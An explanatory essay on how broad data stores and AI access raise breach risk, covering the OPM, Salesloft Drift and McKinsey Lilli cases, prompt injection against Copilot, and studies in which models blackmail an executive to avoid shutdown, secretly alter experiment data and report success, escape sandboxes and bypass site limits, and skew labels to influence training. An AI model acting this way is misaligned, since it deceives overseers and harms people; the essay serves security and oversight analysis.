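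The count gives every pair equal weight, but most pairs, such as the canteen menu and the parking permits, reveal almost nothing when combined. A list of agents' code names and a list of their real names may be worth more than the other 44 pairs together. If an organisation splits its compartments at random, there is a 44% chance that both lists end up in the same system, where the split hardly protects them. If they end up apart, a thief has to break into both systems, but the organisation's own staff can't use AI to connect the lists either. Anyone deciding how much access to grant therefore has to consider how valuable particular pairs are as well as how many there are.

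The count also depends on the two systems being separate. If the same administrator's password opens both, the worst single loss is still 45 pairs.

### The background checks at OPM

OPM's *Cybersecurity Resource Center* describes two thefts from the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), one of the background investigation records that the first section used to illustrate aggregation, and another of personnel files on 4.2 million current and former employees. The 21.5 million people in the background records included 1.8 million who had never applied for an investigation, mostly applicants' spouses and partners. The records also covered acquaintances, past addresses and jobs, and any health, criminal or financial history that came up. Some also contained investigators' findings from interviews.

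OPM first counted 1.1 million people with stolen fingerprints. It raised the figure to 5.6 million only in September 2015, after finding archived records that it had not analysed (OPM, 2015).

The intruders reportedly got in with a contractor employee's login details, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber Intrusion into U.S. Office of Personnel Management* (2015). One person's login therefore gave access to a store covering most of the federal government's cleared workforce.

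A single background file could help a foreign service blackmail or recruit one person. A nearly complete collection is more dangerous than the same files held separately because it also reveals who is missing, as officials feared in Beijing. In an invented embassy with 100 staff, ten are intelligence officers who have no file in the stolen records. If the thieves hold half of the other 90 people's files, 55 people appear to be missing, and only 18% of them are officers. If the thieves hold 99% of those files, nearly twice as many, about 11 people appear to be missing, and 92% of them are officers.

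The files also revealed how the government chooses whom to trust. Foreign Policy's *China Used Stolen Data to Expose CIA Operatives in Africa and Europe* reports that American officials feared China would study the files to design ideal applicants for sensitive jobs. A former deputy director of the Defense Intelligence Agency said the agencies changed their screening in response.

The thieves' use of the records is harder to establish. Foreign Policy's sources said that from about 2013 Chinese intelligence was quickly identifying undercover CIA officers as they arrived in Africa and Europe. CIA officials believed that China had combined personnel records with stolen travel and health data. Fox News reported that William Evanina, the top US counterintelligence official, said foreign services had "absolutely" used stolen data against American operatives, but that how they had used it was classified.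 Much of this evidence comes from anonymous officials who inferred a cause from its effects. The Council on Foreign Relations was sceptical of the scenario, arguing that the CIA is good at its job. One former senior CIA officer told Foreign Policy that officers rely more on tradecraft than on cover for protection.

The loss could have been larger. According to the Congressional Research Service, OPM had reportedly tried to take over Scattered Castles, the intelligence agencies' own database of clearance holders, and create a single system. The agencies refused because they thought a combined system would be more vulnerable to hacking. OPM did begin sending clearance data to Scattered Castles in the 2014 fiscal year, but it is unclear whether any data came back, and officials denied that the theft affected that database. By refusing to combine the systems, the agencies gave up some convenience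 to limit how much they could lose at once. In contrast, wide sharing had helped one insider leak American diplomatic cables in 2010.

### Salesloft Drift and the store of keys

A store is even more attractive if it contains credentials for other stores. Drift, sold by the software company Salesloft, is an AI chat agent that businesses put on their websites to talk to potential customers. It passes what it learns to the business's other software using access tokens, which are strings of characters that let one program use another without a password. Anyone who copies a token can usually use it the same way, so Salesloft was holding credentials for its customers' systems.

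Intruders had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing code, at times between March and June 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*. They then reached Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens. In Google's report on the campaign, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that the thieves used the tokens from 8 to 18 August to export data from Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records.

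CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* reports that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. A Google analyst said that a single token stolen from Salesloft gave the thieves access to the tokens of any organisation linked to Drift. They then used a program to automate the theft from each organisation. Without Drift's store of tokens, they would have had to find a way into each company separately.

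The figure of 700 is a count of possible victims. Salesforce said the theft affected a "small number of customers", and The Hacker News (2025) reported in September that 22 companies had confirmed they were affected. Companies don't like to announce that they have lost data, so the true number is probably higher than 22.

The stolen tokens could open services besides Salesforce, including Slack, Google Workspace, Amazon's S3 storage, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI, according to Krebs on Security's *The Ongoing Fallout from a Breach at AI Chatbot Maker Salesloft* (2025). The thieves don't seem to have used all of this access. For example, Larsen and colleagues found that the thieves had read email in only a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

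The thieves seem to have wanted the Salesforce data mainly for the credentials it contained, and they searched it for passwords and access to cloud services. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2025) reported that the intruder looked around for several days, then copied the text of its customer support cases in just over three minutes. Cloudflare searched the same text and found 104 Cloudflare access tokens, though it saw no sign that anyone had misused them. It doesn't ask customers for such tokens, but people with a technical problem sometimes paste them into a message, so the support system had accumulated them unintentionally.

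AI agents make stores like Drift's more common, because an agent needs a key to everything it reads or operates. Composio holds such keys for agents' developers. *The Composio Breach* (Kapoor, 2026) describes how attackers in May 2026 used one employee's email token to take about 5,241 keys and 5,001 GitHub tokens. A month earlier, intruders entered the cloud company Vercel through a small AI office tool that one of its employees used. The tool's compromise may have affected hundreds of users across many organisations (Help Net Security, *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool*, 2026).

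### McKinsey's Lilli

Lilli is an AI assistant that the consulting firm McKinsey built for its own staff. It searches more than 100,000 internal documents, and over 70% of the firm uses it. On 28 February 2026, an AI agent run by the security company CodeWall broke into it. CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* says that the agent started without login details or inside knowledge, worked without human help, and could read and change the whole production database within two hours.

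According to CodeWall, the database held 46.5 million chat messages in plain text, 728,000 files, 57,000 user accounts and 3.68 million passages from the documents that Lilli searched. Parts of the system answered requests from people who hadn't logged in, and one of those parts handled their input carelessly. Programmers have known about this kind of mistake for decades, and it has little to do with AI.

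McKinsey confirmed the flaw and said it had fixed it within hours. It told The Stack that an investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, had found "no evidence that client data or client confidential information were accessed" by CodeWall or anyone else. CodeWall sells this kind of testing and ends its account by inviting customers to get in touch, so it has a reason to make the break-in sound dramatic. Both accounts can be true, because CodeWall describes what its agent could reach and says it opened only what it needed to prove the point, while McKinsey's statement is about what someone actually opened.

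Consultants used Lilli to discuss strategy, mergers and client work. Before Lilli, many of these conversations would have taken place in separate emails and meetings, or not at all. Chat logs pile up in one place as a by-product of using an assistant. Leaks of consumer chat logs also show this. The owners of the logs may not think of them as a store that needs guarding.

The same database held Lilli's system prompts, the model's standing instructions on how to answer and what to refuse. CodeWall found 95 sets of these instructions and model settings, and its agent could have rewritten the prompts. An intruder might have instructed Lilli to understate a particular risk in every financial analysis, or to put confidential details in text that consultants would send to clients. Wharton's *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026) compares this to a supply-chain compromise "at the level of reasoning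 itself". Changing the prompts would have compromised the integrity of Lilli's answers for every user at once, a separate harm from the loss of confidentiality if messages were stolen.

CodeWall claims that such a change would leave no trace in the logs, but that depends on how an organisation sets up its database, since many databases can record every change. McKinsey could also have stored the instructions separately from the chat logs, so that the same flaw would not have exposed both.

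### Attacks for $20

CodeWall's founder told The Stack that the break-in used $20 worth of AI model time. That figure leaves out the cost of building the agent, paying the staff who ran it and making any failed attempts on other companies. McKinsey's own scanners and outside testers had missed the flaw for more than two years.

Other reports suggest that attackers are getting similar savings. Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* describes an attacker who used AI to plan, build and run a campaign that stole thousands of credentials, all in under six hours. ARTEX is a free tool in which AI agents carry out most of an attack. Help Net Security reports that a group linked to China used it against more than 200 organisations, mostly government and defence bodies, in 11 days.

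When an attempt cost €4,000, each of the ten offices was safe because its records weren't worth the expense. If an attempt costs €20, a thief has reason to attack all ten. Scattering records across small stores used to protect them partly by making theft tedious, but software removes that protection by automating the work.

Skilled people are still scarce, though. In the ARTEX campaign, a human operator steered the agents at important moments, and the security company CrowdStrike confirmed post-intrusion activity at only nine of the targets. As long as attackers have to choose where their experts work, the largest stores will continue to attract a disproportionate share of attacks.

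### The case for one well-guarded store

The best objection to dividing data is that one well-guarded store may be safer than many neglected ones. A large provider can afford a full-time security team, watch for intruders at night and fix a flaw for every customer at once, while ten small offices may share one overworked technician.

The OPM theft supports this objection more than it first seems to. *The OPM Data Breach* (2016), a staff report from the House Oversight Committee's Republican majority, blamed poor security. As quoted by FedSmith (2016), the report concluded that "basic, required security controls" and quicker use of better tools could have significantly delayed the theft and might have prevented it. On this view, OPM's large store was poorly guarded, so the theft is weak evidence about the risk to well-guarded ones.

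The Drift thefts are also evidence for central defence. The thieves got in through a smaller company that held tokens for Salesforce and Google, without breaking into the core systems of either. When Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled every Drift token on 20 August, the attacks stopped for all customers at once. The cancellation cut off the intruder at Cloudflare three days before Cloudflare learned of the problem, but the intruder had already copied Cloudflare's data on 17 August.

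But putting data in one place doesn't by itself make it secure. The House report, quoted in Washington Examiner's *House Republicans Say Lack of 'Cyber Hygiene' Led to OPM Hack*, said that OPM's leaders had neglected basic precautions "despite years of warnings" from the agency's inspector general. McKinsey had money and expert staff, and still missed an old kind of flaw. A provider's defences also do little to stop someone who presents a valid token. Petri's *Why OAuth Blind Spots Keep Putting SaaS Supply Chains at Risk* describes one precaution that worked in the Drift case, which the login company Okta had taken itself. Okta had limited which internet addresses could connect to its Salesforce account, so the thieves couldn't use its stolen token.

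These incidents don't show whether central or scattered stores lose less data overall. Famous breaches are a biased sample because large thefts make the news, while many small ones may go unreported or unnoticed. A fair test would compare losses over several years at similar organisations, some with central stores and some with scattered ones.

Some invented numbers show where the disagreement lies. Suppose ten neglected stores hold one compartment each, and each store has a 20% chance of being breached in a given year. One well-guarded store holding all ten compartments has a 5% chance. The neglected stores lose two compartments a year on average, and the guarded one loses half a compartment. But the guarded store has a 5% chance each year of losing all ten at once, while the chance of all ten neglected stores being breached in the same year is about one in ten million if they fail independently.

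The guarded store is the better choice for customers' payment card details, because the harm is roughly proportional to the number of cards and banks can issue new ones. For the identities of undercover officers, a 5% annual chance of losing everything may be unacceptable however low the average loss is. The harm grows faster than the collection, as the embassy example shows, and officers' fingerprints can't be replaced.

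Neglected stores are still a bad way to protect even the second kind of data. Over 20 years, each one in the example has a 99% chance of being breached at least once, so a patient intelligence service could collect most of them one at a time. Division works best if the owner can guard each part about as well as it would have guarded the whole. The parts must also fail independently. Drift's customers kept their data in hundreds of separate Salesforce accounts, but those accounts could be breached together because the customers had all given keys to the same supplier.

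An organisation can also centralise its safeguards without letting one key open everything. Composio said its breach leaked only 0.3% of the connections in active use, according to its customer Hatz AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* reported that intruders reached an old system in October 2026 at OpenCode, which stores teams' keys to AI models, and that the company said 1.4% of that service's users were affected. Both companies had a reason to make their losses sound small. Even so, a breach can expose only a small part of a central store, whereas at Salesloft one token led to the tokens of every linked customer.

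## How broad access is misused without a break-in

Intruders needed a stolen login, a copied token or a software flaw to reach the data at OPM, Salesloft and McKinsey. An organisation can also lose control of an AI system while its access controls are working, either because an outsider tricks the system or because the system misuses its own permissions.

### The confused deputy

In 1988 Norm Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy*, described a fault from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. It involved a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run, and it happened in five steps:

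1. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file where it would write debugging notes.
2. Tymshare wanted statistics on how people used the programming language, so it let the compiler write files in its own system directory.
3. The same directory held the company's billing records.
4. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place for the debugging notes.
5. The compiler asked the operating system to open that file. The operating system found that the compiler had permission to write there and opened it, and the notes overwrote the billing records.

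The user never had permission to change the billing file. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because its authority came from two sources. It needed the user's authority to write debugging notes and the company's to write statistics, but it could not specify which one it was using for a particular file.

The obvious repairs didn't work. A rule blocking writes to the billing file by name would leave other sensitive files in the directory exposed, and someone would have to update it for each new file. A rule blocking writes to the whole directory would stop people with good reasons to write there. The code that saved debugging notes was correct when its author wrote it and became dangerous only when Tymshare gave the compiler the extra permission. Connecting an AI system to another source can cause the same kind of fault, because a harmless feature may become harmful once the system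 can reach something new.

Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. Users would have to give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, and they couldn't give it one for the billing records unless they had one themselves.

### Prompt injection

An AI agent that reads email is in much the same position as the compiler. It acts with its user's authority but takes in text from anyone who can write to that user. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy problem, in which the agent uses its user's authority to follow instructions in untrusted content.

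Hardy's remedy is harder to apply to a language model. The compiler's two kinds of output came from separate pieces of code, so a programmer could attach a different authority to each. A model receives its designers' instructions, the user's request and any retrieved documents as one sequence of text, and all of it influences the output. The sentence "please send the figures to the auditor" looks the same whether it comes from the user's request or a stranger's email.

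Designers can label outside text and train the model not to follow instructions in it, but the model may still follow them. Database programmers can reject input that doesn't fit a fixed format, but *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) points out that ordinary language is too flexible for this kind of check. Information-flow controls, which operate outside the model, are meant to keep instructions separate from outside text.

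Reddy and Gujral study a flaw that researchers at Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in January 2025. An attacker could send an employee an email that looked like ordinary business but contained instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, its retrieval software fetched the email along with internal material. Copilot then put sensitive details from that material into a web address in its answer. The employee's software loaded the address automatically, which sent the details to the attacker. Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025, before Aim Security published it, and there was no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

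The attacker needed no account, because Copilot could already read whatever the employee could read. The most that a single attack could expose therefore depended on whose Copilot retrieved the attacker's email. An intern's might have exposed a few project folders, while a finance director's might have exposed the whole company's accounts. Copilot's permission check didn't block the access, because the employee was allowed to open the documents.

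Copilot could not send email by itself, but displaying an answer was enough to send data out. The attack also required less access than tampering with Lilli's prompts, which an intruder could do only after breaking into McKinsey's database.

Researchers paid little attention to this kind of leak for years. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, classified 1,322 papers on AI privacy from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025. Of these, 92% dealt with models memorising their training data or with cryptographic protection for chats. Leaks through agents, inference of personal details and the gathering of scattered public information together accounted for less than 8%.

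### How often injection succeeds

AI companies now publish success rates for prompt injection, and the rates depend on how many times an attacker can try. VentureBeat reported results from a February 2026 Anthropic document on an agent that operated a computer through its screen. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate reached 78.6%, and safeguards reduced it only to 57.1%.

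Newer models are much harder to trick. A benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan uses 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios that involve coding, tools and screen control. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) gives these rates for attackers who could try 15 times:

| Model | Attack success after 15 attempts |
|---|---:|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
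| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |

For Opus 5, one attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time. If every attempt had the same independent chance $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts would be

$$1 - (1 - p)^k.$$

With $p = 0.002$ and $k = 15$, the formula gives 3.0%, slightly above the measured 2.0%. For the February agent, it predicts near-certain success after 200 attempts, well above the measured 78.6%. These gaps suggest that attacks succeed quickly on some tasks but fail on others no matter how often someone tries. Persistence therefore helps an attacker less than the formula implies, but it still raised the success rate against Opus 5 tenfold.

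Safeguards around the model also help. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded 3.7% of the time without extra protection. None succeeded in 129 scenarios when one filter scanned what the model read and another blocked dangerous actions. That result is still statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3% per scenario, and real attackers can adapt to the filters once they know about them.

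Later results give no reason to think the problem has gone away. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports an October figure from OpenAI that implies about one attack in 35 succeeded when the attacker's instructions were in outside content. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of long office tasks that the security company PromptArmor published in November, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in finding them.

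A single headline rate can also mislead. Anthropic announced in June that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on Gray Swan's benchmark. But Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* pointed out that the model and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection, and that Anthropic gave this little prominence under a reassuring headline.

Whether a 2% success rate is low depends on what the assistant can reach. An email costs almost nothing to send, so if the assistant can reach records worth €10,000 to a thief, even a 0.2% chance of success is worth taking because the expected return is €20 per email.

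### When the system misuses its own access

An AI system may also misuse its access when no outsider has tricked it. Anthropic tested this in 2025 by giving Claude control of an email account with access to all of a fictional company's messages. In *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial*, Graves (2026) recounts how the model learned that an executive named Kyle planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It wrote to Kyle, threatening to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

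Anthropic then tried similar setups on 16 models from several companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta. Most of them showed some tendency to blackmail, and other setups led models to leak confidential information. The model had permission to read the messages and send email, so it could blackmail Kyle without hacking an account or stealing a file. But it had to compile information from two messages, one that gave it a reason to threaten Kyle and another that contained something it could use against him.

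The researchers had placed both facts in the mailbox for the model to find, and few real mailboxes would contain both. Anthropic later blamed the behaviour on internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. If so, the model was following a familiar story, which makes the result less mysterious. But a real office could also resemble that story, and the harm to someone in Kyle's position would be the same.

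Later models did much better on the original test. Graves notes that Anthropic reported a blackmail rate "near zero" for Claude Sonnet 4.5. However, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rate rose from 0% to about 7% when researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being in a test. Some of the good behaviour therefore seems to have depended on the model recognising that it was being tested.

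Lynch and colleagues also looked for new kinds of failure in simulated workplaces. In one scenario, an AI company's research agent objected to an approved experiment that would remove a model's ability to report on itself. Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. In one run it replaced the experiment's data with zeros, let the job finish and reported a normal success. It admitted the change only when the project leader asked direct questions. Kimi K2.6 hid an intervention in one of 20 runs. Ten other models never hid one in 200 runs, though most sometimes intervened openly without permission.

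In another scenario, an agent ran on the laptop of Marcus, the founder of a failing startup. He asked it to tell investors how much money they would get back. The agent could read the company's files, which showed a suspicious $35,000 payment to Marcus. In one run, GPT-5.5 helped him disguise the payment in the records. In another, it sent information from his laptop to a lawyer, then warned the investors after he had told it to stop. The warning might have protected people from fraud, but the agent would have done the same damage if it had misread the files and Marcus was innocent.

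These results can't be used to estimate how often deployed agents misbehave. The researchers searched for failures and adjusted the scenarios against particular models, which also makes comparisons between models unreliable. With only 20 runs per model, a failure that never appeared could still have a true rate above 10%. In a scenario about leaking safety data, models sent confidential information outside the company in 9 of 260 runs.

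### Unauthorised actions on real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which Claude had reached the open internet. A later scan of 481 million transcripts brought the number of incidents to four, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

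A configuration mistake had left Claude connected to the internet, although its instructions described a simulation without internet access. It had not been trying to escape. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs. Anthropic noted that the models ran without the classifiers and monitoring it normally uses for released products.

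The configuration mistake explains how Claude got access, but not everything Claude did with it. Anthropic investigated and found that Claude tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that it was on the real internet, and was willing to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models raised the assessed risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after the incidents.

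The incidents Anthropic disclosed in October were milder but closer to ordinary office work. They occurred during tests and internal use, and some involved federal, state and local government websites. Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal, Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping when it couldn't finish a task, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

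Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* describes a task in which Mythos 5 had to identify the location in a photograph. The model tried to use a government property map but couldn't click the links, so it found access tokens and queried the map's server directly. The website had been sending those tokens to every visitor's browser, so the model didn't have to steal them, but the data normally cost money.

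In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through example tasks on randomly chosen webpages when it reached a page about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia. It submitted a tip falsely claiming to remember someone who matched the description, although the page described no suspect. Its instructions prohibited it from logging in or sharing personal information, but didn't mention submitting forms. A list of prohibited actions has the same weakness as a list of prohibited filenames in Hardy's compiler, because whoever writes it has to think of every case in advance.

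The police had marked the tip as spam, and Anthropic didn't discover it until late September. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* quotes the department calling the two-month delay "unacceptable". The US government said it now required AI companies to notify organisations affected by such incidents.

Anthropic's newest models are less likely to use access they shouldn't have, at least in tests. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to limit what a program can reach. Models could complete most of the tasks only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5.

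The fall from 39% to 3.1% is substantial, and the rate in ordinary work could be even lower because the test made escape tempting. But Mythos 5.2 was more likely than earlier Claude models to express suspicion that it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. The blackmail result for Sonnet 4.5 suggests this is a serious limitation.

### Can a model be a counterintelligence problem?

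So far, the misuse has mostly involved sending something out or changing something. Graves, who chairs the intelligence studies department at The Citadel, an American military college, is more concerned about models that influence what an institution believes. In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that within a couple of years the agency's analysts would have AI co-workers to help draft key judgments. Graves argues that agencies should treat such a system as a counterintelligence subject and keep checking whether it is trustworthy, as they do with employees after granting them a clearance.

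Her concern is limited to AI systems that have trusted access, some discretion and enough influence to shape what officials see, but whose own workings are hard to inspect. It excludes wrong answers, which are an accuracy problem, and hacked models, which are a cybersecurity problem.

Her closest comparison is with Kim Philby, a senior officer in Britain's MI6 who spied for the Soviet Union. Philby ran the section responsible for countering Soviet intelligence and later became MI6's chief liaison with American intelligence in Washington. He stole secrets, but his positions also let him influence how both countries interpreted Soviet activity. Graves argues that a model that selects and summarises reports has similar influence even if it never leaks one.

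A small bias in selection can have a large effect. Suppose an agency receives 200 reports about troops near a border, of which 40 suggest an attack and 160 suggest an exercise, and a model selects ten for a brief. A representative sample would include two warnings on average. If the model is half as likely to select a warning as any other report, the average falls to about one. Every report in the brief is genuine, so an analyst who checks the citations will find nothing wrong.

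Lynch and colleagues provide some experimental support for this concern. They asked models to label whether another AI had followed its operator's instructions in a transcript. The other AI had refused on ethical grounds in every transcript, so the correct label was always "non-compliant". When the prompt warned that this label would be used to train future models not to refuse, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of cases. When the prompt described the opposite consequence, the error rate fell to 16.7%. The transcripts were identical, so the model's view of the consequences must have affected what it reported. A stricter definition of compliance reduced the error rate from 85.6% to 6.7%, mostly because the model then declined to give a label. The researchers had chosen subjects that Claude models tend to care about, and other companies' models made far fewer errors.

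The experiment also suggests how an agency could distinguish Graves's problem from ordinary inaccuracy. The agency could give a model the same reports several times, changing only what it tells the model officials will do with the answer. An inaccurate model would make similar mistakes each time, whereas a model trying to influence the decision would change its account.

The comparison between AI systems and spies holds best for access. Robert Hanssen worked in FBI counterintelligence and, over more than two decades, gave Moscow secrets that his job allowed him to see. The FBI caught him with evidence from a Russian source after routine monitoring had failed. Aldrich Ames passed polygraph tests while spying on the CIA from within. Similarly, a clean test record is weak evidence that a model is trustworthy if the model can tell when it is being tested.

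The comparison with human insiders holds less well for motives. Investigators look for debts, grievances and foreign contacts because people usually spy for money, ideology or ego, or under coercion. Graves accepts that a model has none of these motives. Prison doesn't deter it, and it has no foreign handler waiting for its reports unless an adversary supplies one. But an adversary may be able to redirect a model mid-task by putting instructions in a document, which is much quicker than recruiting an officer.

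In other respects a model is easier to investigate than a person. An agency can copy it, pause it, examine its internal activity and run it through the same situation thousands of times. The agency can keep a complete record of which reports the model read. Graves concludes that an agency that could inspect a model but chose not to would have trouble defending that choice later.

A flawed model can also affect more offices at once than Philby, who could work in only one at a time, because an agency may run the same model at every desk. If the model underrates warnings, it will do so in every brief, and a second copy asked to check the first may repeat the mistake. The agency can fix every copy at once, but it would still have to find the past judgments that relied on the faulty version, and Graves is right that a software patch can't do this. The more subjects the model had covered, the longer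 that review would take.

One of Graves's examples suggests that counterintelligence is only part of the answer. Before the Yom Kippur War of 1973, Israeli intelligence had reports of Egyptian and Syrian preparations but assumed that Egypt wouldn't attack without air superiority, an error that didn't require a spy. A model that learned a similar assumption from an agency's old reports could mislead analysts in the same way, and rival analysis would probably expose the error better than an investigation of the model.

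### Why breadth makes both kinds of misuse worse

Every source that an AI system reads is another place where someone can leave instructions for it. Suppose a company has ten sources, each of which receives one hostile message a year, and each message has a 2% chance of tricking an assistant that reads it. If one assistant reads all ten sources, the chance of at least one success in a year is

$$1 - 0.98^{10} \approx 18\%.$$

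A success exposes all ten sources, so the company loses about 1.8 sources a year on average. If ten separate assistants each read one source, the average falls to 0.2. If two assistants each read five, it is just under one.

The earlier comparison assumed that large and small systems were equally likely to be breached, so splitting a store didn't change the average number of compartments exposed. With prompt injection, the broader system is more likely to be compromised, and a compromise does more damage. The exact figures assume that each message succeeds or fails independently of the others. In practice, a message that works once may work again on the same model, so successes would tend to cluster.

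Sources also differ in who can write to them. Outsiders can't easily add text to a closed archive, but anyone can send a message to a public inbox. Connecting that inbox to an assistant that already reads nine closed archives exposes all nine to anyone who knows the address. The owner would lose 9 of the 45 possible pairs of sources by disconnecting the inbox, but this would remove most of the opportunities for prompt injection.

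It is less certain whether broader access makes a system's own misconduct more frequent, because none of the experiments varied access while holding everything else constant. It probably does in some cases, since a model that works around obstacles has more ways to do so when it can reach more tools and credentials. Broader access also gives a model more to misuse. If Claude had been able to read only the shutdown schedule, it could still have objected to Kyle's plan, but it would not have known about the affair.

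## AI over all classified reporting

American intelligence agencies were arguing about broad access long before they had AI. The need-to-know rule competes with another principle, need to share, under which whoever holds a report must justify keeping it from other agencies. An AI system that read every classified report would apply need to share almost as fully as possible. The government has already tried broad sharing among people on a smaller scale, and that effort ended in the largest leak of American diplomatic cables on record.

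### Need to know and need to share

The modern case for sharing comes from the attacks of 11 September 2001. The 9/11 Commission's 2004 report described resistance to sharing information as the biggest impediment to analysis that uses all sources. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, had information that would have helped identify Nawaf al Hazmi, a future hijacker, in January 2000, but it hadn't distributed the information and nobody asked for it. In other cases, an agency sent a report only within a compartment, or someone asked for a report and the rules prevented the agency from sharing it.

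The al Hazmi case is a problem for the need-to-know rule because an analyst can't request a report without suspecting that it exists. The 9/11 Commission argued that the rule assumes officials can tell in advance who will need which information. It also thought the incentives discouraged sharing, because officials risked prosecution or discipline for sharing too much but faced no penalty for sharing too little.

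The Commission proposed that agencies keep their own databases but let other agencies search them. Each report would begin with the information in its most shareable form, and the agency would hold details of its sources and methods separately. Users could request those details, the network's rules would determine whether they received them, and every query would leave an audit trail. Retrieval systems for AI follow a similar plan. AI might also compare each new intercept with years of older reports without anyone having to ask.

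Congress acted on much of this in a 2004 law. According to the Center for Public Integrity, the law created a director of national intelligence to coordinate the agencies, put many of their counterterrorism staff in one place, and required the agencies to share information about terrorism.

### The leak of 251,287 cables

The Defense Department had already started its own sharing programme. According to testimony reported by Courthouse News, the programme began in 2003 and became a database called Net-Centric Diplomacy three years later. The database put State Department cables, the written reports that diplomats send to Washington, on SIPRNet, the military's network for secret information. Nearly half a million employees and contractors could read them there, according to the Deccan Herald's summary of a *Washington Post* investigation. Defence lawyers at the later trial put the number at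 a million or more.

The State Department had no way to give these users individual passwords or to watch what they did. The database, which was a finalist for an award for excellence in government in 2006, had no feature for detecting mass downloads. A few officials worried early on about unauthorised access, but mostly because of individuals' privacy.

In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied the cables and gave them to WikiLeaks, a website that publishes secret documents. PBS quotes WikiLeaks' count of 251,287. Manning used a free program that downloads files automatically. A forensic analyst told the court there were more than 149,000 connections to a military server in a single day, an average of about 1.7 a second. Prosecutors accused Manning of hacking, but a State Department manager who studied the firewall logs found no sign of any tool for bypassing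 the firewall.

The loss could have been much larger. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Agencies Boost Surveillance of Classified Networks* (2011), Patrick Kennedy, the State Department's under secretary for management, says his department sent 2.4 million cables through other systems while it was posting some 250,000 on SIPRNet. Manning therefore got about 9% of the total. Diplomats had captions for restricting a cable's distribution, and the leaked cables generally had a caption allowing wide distribution. But dividing information protects it only if people put it in the right part, and the Deccan Herald adds that confused users had also put records of very sensitive talks with foreign leaders into the database.

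Tom Ferguson, a senior defence intelligence official, told senators in March 2011 that the Department of Defense had knowingly taken a risk. It had wanted forces to be able to "reach into any database", as quoted in Route Fifty's *DOD need for info-sharing speed backfired with WikiLeaks* (2011).

The State Department reacted first, cutting its database off from one classified network in November 2010. It described the step as temporary, according to AFP's *US State Dept limits military access to its database* (2010). It moved the database from SIPRNet to the Top Secret network, according to emptywheel's *One Year After Collateral Murder Release*. Military commands began monitoring SIPRNet for unusual behaviour, and the intelligence agencies planned limits on copying, printing and exporting.

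President Obama followed with an executive order in October 2011. DVIDS's *Obama Announces New Classified Information Safeguards* explains that the order made senior Defense Department and NSA officials jointly responsible for protecting secrets on computer networks. SC Magazine's *White House order tackles insider threat post-WikiLeaks* reported that it also required agencies on those networks to run programs for detecting insider threats. In September 2012 the State Department's deputy inspector general called progress on fixing the database's weaknesses "very slow".

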